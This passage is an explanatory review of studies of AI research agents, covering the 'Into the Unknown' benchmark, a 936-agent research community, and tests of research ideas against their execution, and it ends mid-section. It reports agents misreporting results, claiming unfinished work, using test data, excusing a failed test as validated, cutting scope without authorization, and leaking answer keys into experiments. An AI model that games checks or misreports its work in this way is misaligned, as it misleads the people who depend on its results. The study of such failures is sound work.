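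## Fifteen follow-up directions set by national-laboratory scientists

*Into the Unknown*, a benchmark that Lee and colleagues released in October 2026, covers several fields of computational science, including machine learning. Four of its 15 research questions concern quantum computing, and three concern scientific machine learning, which uses learned models for tasks such as solving physical equations. The rest come from computational chemistry, materials science, plasma physics, imaging and color science, and some of those also involve training a model. An agent can work on all 15 questions using only code.

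In the two shadow evaluations, experts graded finished papers. Lee and colleagues instead had ten scientists set the conditions for a good paper before seeing any agent's work, then used an AI judge to apply them. This let them test nine agents on every question. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed on integrity and none met all the conditions.

### From a short proposal to two rubrics

Nearly all the scientists work or used to work at US Department of Energy laboratories such as Los Alamos and Sandia. Each started from their own published or nearly published work and proposed, in two or three sentences, a follow-up that nobody had published as far as they knew. The goal of some proposals is a method that beats an existing one on a specified measure. About half are more exploratory, with goals such as finding out where a theory of plasma stops matching simulations or how much hardware noise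 a quantum method can tolerate.

Claude Opus 5 expanded each proposal into a detailed task specification and two rubrics, which are lists of questions for the judge. The scientists then corrected the drafts line by line, making 112 edits. For example, one direction concerns programs that choose where to take the next measurement in an X-ray experiment. The draft required a method that was faster on a "vast majority" of five test functions. The scientists changed this to a large speedup on at least four of the five, which they defined as getting as close to the true function with at most half the measurements as two existing methods do with all of them.

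The direction-specific rubric covers what the scientist wanted from the follow-up, and the integrity rubric covers whether a reader can trust the paper, for instance whether every reported number traces back to a log. Agents received all of these conditions in the specification, so none failed because of an undisclosed requirement.

A scientist who reads a long first draft written by Claude will probably correct wrong requirements but may leave unnecessary ones in. Some conditions could therefore go beyond what the scientist would have asked for because they reflect Claude's idea of a thorough paper.

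Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and could search the web. It had eight high-end graphics processors for six of the questions and an ordinary server for the other nine. Agents had no time limit. When an agent stopped, the scaffold restarted it and prompted it to assess its own work, up to five times or until the agent judged the submission complete.

### Three conditions and two pass marks

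A valid submission has to meet three conditions. Integrity means the work contains no fabrication or unverifiable claims. Completeness means the paper, code and logs contain everything the specification required. Sufficiency means the results meet the scientist's success criteria.

The judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded each submission four times. An item counts as passed only if it passed in at least three of the four gradings. The main result uses strict grading, which requires a submission to pass every item for a condition. Lee and colleagues also report a lenient version that requires 90% of the items.

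The difference is larger than it sounds. The integrity rubric has about 18 items per submission, going by the counts that Alfaqeeh and colleagues give in their own analysis of the benchmark. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of passing each item, and the items are independent. Its chance of passing all 18 is

0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.40.

Under 90% grading it can miss one item, since 17 of 18 is 94%, and its chance rises to

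0.95¹⁸ + 18 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁷ ≈ 0.77.

The direction-specific rubric is longer, with roughly 60 items. Even an agent with a 97% chance of passing each item would pass all of them only about 16% of the time (0.97⁶⁰ ≈ 0.16).

Strict grading makes sense for integrity, because one invented result makes a paper untrustworthy. It is harder to justify for completeness, where a submission with sound experiments can fail over one missing log.

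### Results for nine agents

The running times in the last column come from Alfaqeeh and colleagues.

| Agent | Integrity items passed | Direction items passed | Integrity passes, strict (of 15) | Integrity passes, 90% (of 15) | Median hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 | 13 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 | 9 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 | 9 | 5.3 |
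| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 | 0 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 | 0 | 19.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 | 0 | 5.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 | 0 | 13.9 |

None of the bottom six agents reached even 90% on any question, so strict grading doesn't explain their zeros. Among the top three, failures were concentrated in fewer submissions than the calculation above assumes. If GPT-5.6 Sol had passed each item independently 88.7% of the time, it would have had fewer than two clean submissions out of 15, but it had six.

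Only one submission, by GPT-6 Astra, was complete under strict grading. It also passed on integrity but, like every other submission, did not fully meet the scientist's conditions. Twelve submissions passed at least 90% of the sufficiency items: four by GPT-6 Astra, three each by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and two by Claude Fable 5.

Much of the shortfall in completeness is due to missing paperwork. The judge found that 128 submissions lacked required files or records, or had inadequate ones. These included a dated plan written before the final tests and a separate training log for each random seed. Many good papers by people would probably fail these requirements too, though the benchmark has no human submissions for comparison. The more serious problems are that 83 submissions missed a scientific target and 104 had inadequate analysis or explanation.

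Some of the scientific targets may not be achievable. Nobody has carried out these follow-ups, so nobody knows whether a method twice as efficient as the existing ones exists. Even a good researcher might miss some of the targets.

### What the integrity failures were

A submission can appear in more than one row of this table.

| Type of violation | Submissions (of 135) |
|---|---|
| The paper does not match its code | 90 |
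| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent never completed | 68 |
| The agent used held-out test data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| Baseline results are misreported | 15 |
| Results typed into the code appear as computed ones | 2 |

The three open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, account for 12 of the 15 submissions with misreported baselines and both submissions with typed-in results. GPT-6 Astra had four failures, but the judge recorded only one false claim of completed work and one use of test data, so at least two of the four failed for a reason outside the table's categories. These may have been split decisions, since an item that passes two gradings and fails the other two counts as failed.

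### "41/41" runs complete

Agents had up to five restarts in which to find their own mistakes. One of Claude Fable 5's runs shows how an error could survive them:

1. The agent planned to test four families of kernels, a type of mathematical function, at two settings of a parameter, n = 6 and n = 7.
2. It wrote a program to launch the experiments, but the program included these families only at n = 7.
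3. It wrote a second program to check whether all the experiments had finished. This checker took its list of expected runs from the launcher, not from the plan.
4. The launcher's experiments finished. The checker printed "41/41" and reported no missing outputs.
5. In later reviews the agent trusted the checker, so it never noticed that four planned experiments at n = 6 had not been scheduled.

The checker was calculating

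finished runs / scheduled runs,

which reaches 100% no matter what the launcher leaves out. If the agent had divided by the number of planned runs, and the launcher had omitted nothing else, it would have got 41/45, or 91%. More reviews could not have helped as long as each one relied on the same list.

Claude Opus 4.8 explained away a failure in a test it had written itself. Its task was to improve a simulation of atoms in a metal struck by a fast particle. The simulation blends two models of the forces between atoms, and the agent had to replace the blending rule with one that had a better physical justification. It wrote a test to confirm that the simulation software calculated the new rule correctly, and set the maximum allowed error at 0.0001. The error was 0.0001185, and the test printed "FAIL". The agent then wrote that the rule was validated and blamed the discrepancy on rounding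 in the output file, which may have been the cause.

The agent also reduced the scope of its work during the same run. It stopped a batch of 48 simulations because they were slow, then decided it had time for only 25 to 30 in total, although nobody had set a time limit. The specification required evidence that the new rule kept the simulation stable at higher energies than the old one, but the agent instead argued why it should. It later ran a high-energy test, which the auditors credit as a genuine attempt to recover, but the simulation stayed stable under both rules, so the test showed no improvement. At the end, a script counted the pages of the PDF, searched it for placeholder text and printed "TASK COMPLETE" without testing the science.

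### Reading 64 logs

Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 randomly chosen submissions and found three recurring behaviors. A run can show more than one.

| Behavior | Logs (of 64) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient checking of its own work | 58 | 91% |
| Insufficient backtracking | 34 | 53% |
| Unauthorized scope reduction | 21 | 33% |

Lenient checking covers both cases above, in which an agent treats a narrow check as proof of something broader or accepts a result despite evidence against it. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* misreports this finding by describing the 64 logs, which are records of whole research runs, as "self-assessments".

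The example of insufficient backtracking comes from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was developing a new way to predict the properties of materials. Its method beat the baseline when trained on 80% of the data but did worse when trained on all of it. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged that it had also missed its target for learning from less data and had done worse than the baseline on all three additional materials. It then stopped developing the method, wrote the paper, and confirmed that its records were complete before finishing.

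Reporting those shortfalls was honest and earns credit under the integrity rubric. Lee and colleagues object only that the agent stopped pursuing a goal it had been given when no deadline forced it to. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar pattern in the shadow evaluations, where agents answered criticism by adding caveats. But the target may have been unattainable, in which case more backtracking would have used computing time without changing the result.

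The audit shows that these behaviors are common, but it is weaker evidence that they cause failure, because every submission failed and there were no successful runs to compare with. A successful researcher might also show some lenient checking in a log thousands of steps long.

### Longer runs were not better

The agents had no time limit. DeepSeek V4 Pro's median run lasted 19.5 hours and GPT-6 Astra's lasted 1.3 hours, but GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on both rubrics.

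Lee and colleagues used Somers' D, which ranges from −1 to 1, to measure whether longer runs scored higher. A value of 0 means longer runs score higher as often as lower. When they compared different agents on the same question, D was −0.32 for the direction-specific rubric, so the longer of two runs scored lower about two-thirds of the time. When they compared each agent only with itself across questions, D was −0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero.

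Alfaqeeh and colleagues got the same result by another method, a regression that predicts the integrity score from running time. Without adjustment, runs twice as long scored about 3.6 points lower. After they adjusted for the agent and the question, the difference was 0.4 points, well within the range expected by chance.

Slow agents in this group were therefore mostly weak agents, and working longer did not itself make a paper worse. Extra time didn't make papers better either, but agents chose when to stop. An agent may work longer on a question it finds difficult and still do badly, which would hide any benefit from the extra time. Measuring the effect of time would require giving the same agent different time limits on the same question.

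### GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers

GPT-6 Astra ranked first in the benchmark and was also the judge. Language models can recognize and prefer their own writing, so GPT-6 Astra's 11 passes out of 15 need support from independent evidence.

The benchmark's appendix on reliability gives only partial information. The scientists who wrote the original papers each read three AI-written follow-ups without knowing which agent had written them. Lee and colleagues split the scientists' comments into separate criticisms, then checked whether the rubrics covered each one and whether the judge agreed with it. The table gives averages across papers.

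| What the scientist was asked | Criticisms | Covered by the rubrics | Judge agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper meet the goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 97% | 80% |
| Is it near the standard of your own paper? | 73 | 89% | 69% |

The judge did worst on matters of scientific taste. One scientist complained that a paper summarized earlier research but didn't explain how that research had motivated the new method. The judge had passed it on this point because the paper compared its method with several others.

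The judge agreed perfectly with the scientists on the first question, but the study measured only whether it shared their criticisms. An excessively harsh judge would also have done well, because the study did not measure how often the judge failed a paper on a point that the scientist considered fine. The scientists commented on the papers without checking code or logs, so their answers are weak evidence about the 114 integrity failures. All the papers came from Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the study does not show how GPT-6 Astra grades its own papers.

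A second appendix compares GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as judges, with each grading the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 87% of submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 58%. Lee and colleagues chose GPT-6 Astra because it was more consistent, but a judge could be consistent and still favor its own papers.

Better evidence comes from *Beyond fabrication*, in which Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions with the official instructions and rubrics. On integrity, the two judges compare as follows:

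| Company behind the agent | Submissions | Items failed by GPT-6 Astra | Items failed by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight developers | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

A judge from a rival company also found OpenAI's agents the cleanest by a wide margin, so their lead is unlikely to be just favoritism. Claude Opus 5.5 was the more lenient judge for all three groups, and most lenient toward Anthropic's own agents. This extra leniency could reflect bias, but with 30 submissions the difference between groups could also be chance.

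The choice of judge affects the number of failures much more than it affects the ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of the 30 submissions on integrity, and GPT-6 Astra passed six. The sample deliberately included many submissions that had passed, so the 21 passes in the full benchmark would not necessarily double with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. Still, the count of 114 failures comes from one fairly strict judge, and human experts have not settled the items on which the two judges disagreed.

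### The 105 submissions

Parts of *Into the Unknown* describe a smaller study. The researchers drew the 64 logs from 105 submissions, not 135. The paper mentions nine agents in its description of the experiment but names only seven, omitting GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Seven agents with 15 questions each would produce 105 submissions, so the researchers probably added the two newest agents later and did not update the whole paper.

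If so, the audit of the logs probably left out two of the three best agents, although the paper says its sample spans all nine. The rates of 91%, 53% and 33% may then be too high for current models. In discussing running times, the paper also calls GPT-5.6 Sol the only agent with any integrity passes, which the main results contradict, and gives several percentages that differ by a point or two from the main table. The integrity rubric is meant to catch such mismatches between text and tables. None of this changes the headline result.

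### Invented numbers or misplaced ones

A failed integrity check does not show whether an agent invented its results. MLR-Bench's figure of about 80% has the same limitation because it combines fabricated results with other invalid ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues set out to separate fabrication from misattribution.

The analysis began with the official judge's verdicts on 2,376 integrity items, of which 469 failed. Failures were most common where the judge compared the paper with the work behind it. The failure rate was 52% for items on whether the paper matched its code and 38% for items on whether numbers could be traced, but only 1% for items on typed-in results.

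The judge's notes describe many small discrepancies. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten random seeds when the agent had run nine. Alfaqeeh and colleagues see these as mismatches between the paper and the work, not as cheating. But the tenth run was invented, which, though minor, is more than a record-keeping error.

They then examined 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. For each number, an annotator saw the sentence or table cell it came from and the best matches in the agent's files, and chose one of four labels:

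- traceable, if a file gave this value for the quantity that the paper described (158 numbers)
- wrong source, if the value occurred only for something else (47)
- not found, if no file supported it (6)
- not a claim, if it was a setting or an extraction error (45)

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) had a match somewhere in the files. The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automatic checker had approved, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%. A second annotator independently labeled 48 of the numbers and agreed on 45.

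Unsupported numbers were not rare. In the eight papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues reserved for a final test, about three in ten results lacked proper support after the same correction. Some of the errors are easy to recognize:

| What the paper reported | Where the value came from |
|---|---|
| Fidelity of 0.9992 for the new method | The baseline method |
| An error of 0.045 for the new method | The standard deviation of a different run |
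| An average error over three seeds | One seed |
| An error of 0.144 for the control | A different version of the method |
| 1.57 times as many quantum operations | A line recording that one step took 1.57 seconds |

The first row reports a fidelity of 0.9992, which is nearly perfect. Fidelity measures how closely a quantum state matches the intended one. The agent calculated this value for the method it was supposed to improve on, but a reader would credit it to the new method.

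### How many matches are coincidences

The last row shows a problem with the 81% figure. The annotators had to label 1.57, a ratio of quantum operations, "wrong source" because the same value appeared in the files as a timer reading. The match is probably a coincidence, since an agent is unlikely to have copied such a ratio from a timer. The agent may have calculated the number and not saved it, or invented it.

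Such coincidences are common, because an agent's files contain thousands of numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured this themselves when they tested their checker. They searched the files for decoy values, such as 0.4590 in place of 0.4583, and found a match for 88% of them. If agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, and each had the same chance of a match, the expected number of matches would be

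53 × 0.88 ≈ 47,

which is the number the annotators found.

This doesn't mean the agents invented the numbers. The decoys were close to real results, where matches are easiest to find, and a number invented from nothing might match less often. Apart from the timer, the cases in the table also show a specific and believable mistake, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues say matches with unrelated lines account for only a few of the 47. But the split between 47 and 6 is not, on its own, good evidence that misattribution is more common than fabrication. That conclusion depends on the annotators' reading of individual cases, and the paper gives no count of how many of the 47 have a convincing explanation.

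The six numbers with no match don't prove fabrication either. Some were quoted from earlier papers, and the agent seems to have calculated others while writing without saving them.

Searching an agent's files for a reported number is almost useless as a check, because unsupported numbers so often appear there by coincidence. In the two samples, between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers passed this test.

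### Filling in the numbers automatically

Alfaqeeh and colleagues propose that agents save each result under a descriptive name and have a program insert it into the paper, rather than retyping it. For example, the number in a sentence about the new method's fidelity would come directly from that method's file. They expect this to remove most of the misattribution they saw.

Having a program insert numbers from result files would prevent copying errors and make papers easier to audit, because each number would link to its source. The researchers have not tested this, however, and agents in the benchmark often inserted calculated values this way already. An agent could also link to the wrong file, for example by connecting the sentence about its new method to the baseline's file, and the program would then insert the baseline's 0.9992. Inserting numbers also doesn't help when the surrounding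 text describes an experiment that the agent never ran.

They also propose running their number-matching checker on finished papers. Annotators had judged 78 of the 85 numbers it approved to be traceable. But it approved only about a third of the traceable numbers, and more than half of the numbers it did not approve in the final test were fine. A rejection is therefore only a reason to look more closely at a number.

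Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, accepted nearly all of the traceable numbers but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones. The program accepted seven of the unsupported numbers. The two methods work best together. In a set of numbers that the researchers had not used to adjust either method, both methods accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable.

The researchers also ran the program on the 99 of 135 submissions it could process. On average, it passed 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's. The averages for the other seven agents ranged from 8% to 17%. This supports the judge's favorable assessment of the two OpenAI agents without relying on a language model, though the GPT-6 Astra average covers only four papers.

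The judge passed Claude Opus 5.5 on 90% of integrity items, but the program could approve only 14% of its numbers, about the same as for the weakest agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the judge, which has only two or three items per submission about tracing numbers, checks a few prominent results and misses the rest. They read 14 of the unapproved numbers. Some were traceable but appeared in sentences crowded with other figures, while others were not in any file. They would need to label many more of this agent's numbers to find out which kind is more common.

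## 936 agent studies from 35 laboratories

Outsiders judged the work of most of the agents described so far. From August to November 2026, 936 agents worked as a community, publishing studies on a shared server, criticizing each other's work and eventually running their own journal. The organizers reported the results in *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint that had not been peer reviewed. In *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, Torres (2026) dates the preprint to November 19 and credits it to Samuel Schmidgall, Rehaan Ahmad and 41 coauthors.

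Ahmad and Schmidgall both work for alphaXiv, the preprint discussion site that hosted the experiment. Schmidgall had helped develop Agent Laboratory. In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) had proposed a shared server for agents' reports, because agents that work in isolation can't build on each other's results. The 2026 experiment was a much larger trial of the idea.

### What people chose and what agents chose

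*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), a summary of the preprint, explains that the experiment began with one laboratory, grew to five and ended with 35. Each laboratory's human operators provided the hardware and set the budget and research topics, but they were not to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, adds that the operators picked the language models. It cautions that the laboratories reported their own level of human intervention and that nobody fully verified those reports.

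Within these limits, the agents chose their own hypotheses, experimental designs and analyses, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*. Each agent typically led one study from literature review to publication, so there were as many studies as agents. The agents also exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created. Popular subjects included the later stages of training language models, the internal workings of those models, and AI agents themselves.

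About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents studied much smaller models, mostly open-weight language models with at most 14 billion parameters. Anyone with the right hardware could therefore check a result by running the code, and the organizers released all the papers, code, data, reviews and chat logs.

The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,050 per study, to the output files they came from. A reader can open the linked file to see what a number measured, which makes misattribution much easier to find.

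### Corrections and failed hypotheses

Agents often corrected their own results in front of the whole community. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents made a total of 32 corrections before publication, often within hours of announcing a result. Times Higher Education quotes one that began "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE". There is no count of the errors that went uncorrected, but this openness still contrasts with MLR-Bench, where Claude Code often hid its failures.

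Only 22.6% of the studies found support for their main hypothesis. According to Maier, agents cited negative results as often as positive ones once both earned the same credit. With equal credit, an agent has little reason to disguise a failure. But poor hypotheses and very small experiments would also produce a low success rate, so the rate alone is not a sign of good research.

Other agents audited the studies by recalculating headline findings from the saved output files, and they reproduced every claim they tested. That is a big improvement on *Into the Unknown*, where reported numbers often did not match the recorded evidence. But this kind of audit checks only the last step, from the output file to the paper, so it can't detect a flaw in the experiment.

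### Better marks for rigor

To compare the agents' work with human research, the organizers matched 202 agent studies with human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models, made by Google, then rated the full texts without knowing who had written them. A Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), gives these average scores out of 10:

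| | Agent studies | Human preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Experimental rigor | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents' papers also scored 1.27 points higher for the detail they gave on how to reproduce their results.

The agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, whose agents followed a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories scored slightly below the human preprints, although the difference was not statistically significant. Membership in the community was therefore not enough for agents to outscore human authors, but a detailed procedure may have been, at least with these judges. The procedure may also have influenced which studies the first laboratory produced, and careful replications tend to score well for rigor and poorly for novelty.

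The first laboratory may not explain the whole gap in rigor, however. Suppose it contributed 62 of the 202 papers, one for each agent mentioned above, and all of them received a perfect 10. If the other papers matched the human average of 7, the agents' average would rise by only

(62 / 202) × 3 ≈ 0.9 points,

less than half of the reported gap. Either the first laboratory contributed many more papers, or the others also did better than humans on rigor and lost their advantage on other measures.

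### When "not significant" becomes "no effect"

The agents' most common mistake was treating a null result as proof that no effect existed. They did this in 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported a null result, or about 375 abstracts, which is two in every five studies.

A confidence interval shows what is wrong with this. Suppose an agent tests its new training method on 100 misspelled reviews, and the classifier gets 91 right. After ordinary training, the classifier gets 89 right on a different set of 100. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.24 points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, is

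2 ± 1.96 × 4.24 ≈ 2 ± 8.3,

or from −6.3 to +10.3 points.

The interval includes zero, so the result is not significant. But it also includes a gain of 8 points, which would eliminate nearly three-quarters of the classifier's mistakes. An abstract with the claim "training on misspelled copies does not help" therefore misreports the experiment. The agent could accurately write that its test was too small to determine whether the method helps, hurts or does nothing.

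To show that a method has no useful effect, the agent would first have to decide how large an effect would matter. Suppose it chooses 2 points. It then tests each method on 3,500 reviews and finds accuracies of 89.2% and 89.0%. The interval is now

0.2 ± 1.5,

or from −1.3 to +1.7 points. This result is not significant either, but it rules out a gain of 2 points, so the agent can reasonably say that the method isn't worth using on these reviews.

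If the new method brings a small gain, a test with 100 reviews per method will usually miss it. Because negative results earn equal credit, an agent can get full credit for honestly reporting such a test, even though the report may lead other agents to conclude wrongly that the method failed. It is unclear how many of the 552 null results came from experiments this small.

Some agents also mistook technical faults for findings. In one group of results, the agents had plotted thousands of error messages that a service returned because they had sent it too many requests. They took these errors for the "collapse" of a model that was trying to improve itself.

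### An editor reads the code

One laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research in the last week of the experiment, with agents as authors, referees and editors. The journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. At this price, the referees read only the text of each submission.

The referees stopped work when the journal temporarily ran out of credit for its language models. The agent serving as editor used the time to read the code of three submissions that were waiting for review. Within 15 minutes, it had found a serious problem in each:

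- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions that it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into its experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leaked answers, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and was no longer statistically significant. These percentages are consistent with a 48-question test on which the number of correct answers fell from 44 to 31. If the test was that small, the lower score would mean that the paper had no good evidence for its method, though the method might still work.

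An audit that recalculated the 91.7% from the saved files would have confirmed it, because the program did produce that score, and the ledger would have linked it to the right file. To find the problem, someone had to check what the model had access to when it answered the questions.

### Disclosed and hidden weaknesses

The journal also compared what text-only referees said about 16 flawed drafts and their corrected versions. The referees found the flaw in 11 of the flawed drafts (69%), but they raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected versions because the authors had disclosed the limitation there. The editor concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

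The objection therefore gave almost no information about whether a paper was flawed. If an editor received all 32 versions and rejected the 21 that drew the objection, 11 of the rejected papers would be flawed and 10 would be corrected. Choosing at random would do nearly as well. The policy would also give authors little reason to admit a weakness, since a draft that hid it would fare about as well.

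Running code made the referees' criticisms much more useful. A guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran the scripts on the data that authors had submitted:

| Referee's label | Criticisms tested | Headline conclusion overturned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 | 49% |
| Minor | 120 | 24 | 20% |

The labels were informative but imperfect, since half of the major criticisms overturned a conclusion, compared with a fifth of the minor ones. These figures count criticisms, and referees may have criticized the same paper several times, so they don't mean that half of the studies were wrong. The scripts can also contain mistakes, but a script and its output give the author something specific to dispute, and anyone can rerun the script.

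These results agree with the audit by Luo and colleagues, whose AI auditor also found more faults when it had the logs and code. The journal's guest editor went further by running new tests on the data as well as reading what the authors had left.

### How far to trust the AI judges

The two Gemini models that compared agent and human papers also saw only the text. The preprint gives reason to doubt such judges, since all 21 text-only judges that the organizers tried failed a basic check with scrambled words, which a judge that follows an argument should pass easily. They may have been responding partly to vocabulary and format, which agents imitate well.

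The Gemini judges gave the agents 9.32 out of 10 for matching claims to evidence, a score that is particularly hard to accept. Most abstracts with null results claimed too much, and the agents' journal found overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. The 202 papers may have been better than the rest, especially if many came from the first laboratory. But the judges may also have failed to notice when an experiment was too small to support a confident statement that a method "has no effect."

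Studies of other AI judges have found similar problems. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a survey in which 6,749 scientists from biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. Automated judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, so their ratings are not a neutral standard either. *No. 032* (Torres, 2026) describes a preprint in which review recommendations for the same papers varied by a factor of six between language models. Zhang and colleagues found similar disagreement among their agent reviewers.

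The judges are less likely to have favored their own writing here than in *Into the Unknown*, where GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers, because most of the agents ran on Claude and the judges were Gemini models. A bigger problem within the community is that agents built on the same model may overlook the same errors when they review each other. MoltJournal, another journal for agents, tries to reduce this risk by drawing its referees from different model families where possible.

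### One new idea in five

The Gemini judges scored the agents only 0.4 points below human authors on novelty, but a more concrete comparison showed a much larger gap. The agents' most popular subject was continual learning, which means training a model on new material without losing what it learned before. The organizers compared the 125 main agent studies on this subject with 166 human papers that leading machine-learning and language conferences accepted in 2025 and 2026.

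| | Agent studies | Accepted human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduces a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
| Proposes a fix that beats the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

Times Higher Education gives 89% for the human papers instead of 90%, probably because of rounding. It also presents the figure as a comparison of human and agent research in general, although the figure covers only this subject.

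Most of the agent studies diagnosed a problem using a test environment that the agent had built, but didn't propose a solution. In the film-review example, an agent might collect several kinds of spelling mistakes and show that a classifier trained on each kind in turn forgets the earlier ones. A human team with the same question would be more likely to develop a way to prevent the forgetting, or turn the collection into a benchmark for other researchers. When agents and people studied the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark for the field.

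The organizers separated papers that introduced a new concept from those that only renamed an existing one, a distinction that the novelty check in the first AI Scientist often missed. The comparison still favors the human papers, because they had already been selected by referees, who tend to look for new contributions, and the agent studies had not been selected this way.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the conferences accepted 32% of submissions, as ICLR did in 2025. If 90% of the accepted papers introduced something new and none of the rejected ones did, the share for all submissions would be

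0.32 × 0.90 ≈ 29%.

Even on this extreme assumption, the human share would be 29%, higher than the agents' 20%. Many rejected papers do propose new methods, so the real share is probably well above 29%. Selection may explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it.

Incentives may explain some of the rest. Conferences expect authors to contribute something new, but the agents received the same credit for negative and positive results. They could finish a study by showing that something fails, so they had less reason to look for a remedy.

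### Crowding around familiar problems

The agents did not build long chains of discoveries. Citation chains among their studies were no deeper than chance would produce, and Báo Mới reports that agents preferred to cite work from their own group. This is disappointing given the idea behind AgentRxiv, that agents with a shared server would improve on each other's results.

Sharing could even narrow the search. In controlled trials, agents that saw each other's scores concentrated on an early leading approach instead of exploring alternatives. Anthropic's agents converged similarly in the weak-to-strong study. A community of 936 agents may therefore explore much less than 936 separate attempts would.

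Without human direction, agents mostly chose small models and minor variations on existing benchmarks. Their operators' budgets probably encouraged this, since experiments on large models cost far more. These choices made results easy to check but limited their importance, because a finding about a model with 14 billion parameters may not hold for one many times larger. Limited computing power, rather than poor judgment about which questions matter, could therefore explain some of the agents' lower score for significance. Giving some agents much larger budgets and the same freedom to choose would help separate these explanations.

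The organizers expect better models to avoid many of the coding errors, but write that formulating original questions "still depends on human researchers". The experiment supports that claim for these agents in late 2026. It gives little basis for a forecast, because it did not compare weaker and stronger models under the same conditions and people chose the broad topics.

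## Which stage fails: separate tests of ideas, execution and interpretation

The organizers of the 936-agent community concluded that original questions still have to come from people. Finished papers are poor evidence for this claim, because a weak idea, a bug in the code or a misread result can lead to the same negative finding. To find the weakest stage, researchers have to vary one stage and hold the others fixed.

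### Ideas that look better before anyone tries them

In a blind comparison by Chenglei Si and colleagues, experts rated a language model's written research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers (Kanke, *rTaste*, 2026) but less feasible (Alfaqeeh and colleagues). In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had researchers carry out ideas from the first study, and the model's advantage disappeared.

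People carried out the projects, so an agent's coding errors cannot explain the loss. More likely, the difficulties of a method are not obvious from a short proposal, and readers who have seen no results tend to imagine that it works. The ideas came from a 2024 model, and the result shows only that they lost their advantage, not that they fell behind. It is still evidence against choosing projects by how new they sound. Letting another model choose may not help either, since Kanke cites a 2026 study in which language models strongly favored approval when judging whether proposals were sound.

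### 415 small experiments

Kanke's own study tests newer models and separates the agent that proposes an experiment from the one that runs it. He gave six models seven papers on language processing, all first released in August or September 2026, so that few follow-ups existed for the agents to find.

1. The agent reads a paper and its code, then proposes five small experiments. For each, it writes down a hypothesis and a numerical threshold that the result has to pass.
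2. Before anything runs, it estimates the probability that each result will pass, and ranks the five experiments by how worthwhile they are.
3. A separate agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, carries out every experiment, including those ranked last. It has 45 minutes and one graphics processor for each.
4. Three AI auditors judge whether the experiment was sound and valuable. Two AI judges search for earlier work to decide whether it was new.

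After the study, three AI reviewers also judged which experiments went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would think of. Each model worked both alone and as a team of copies, and the table combines the results from both setups. An experiment can count in both of the last two columns.

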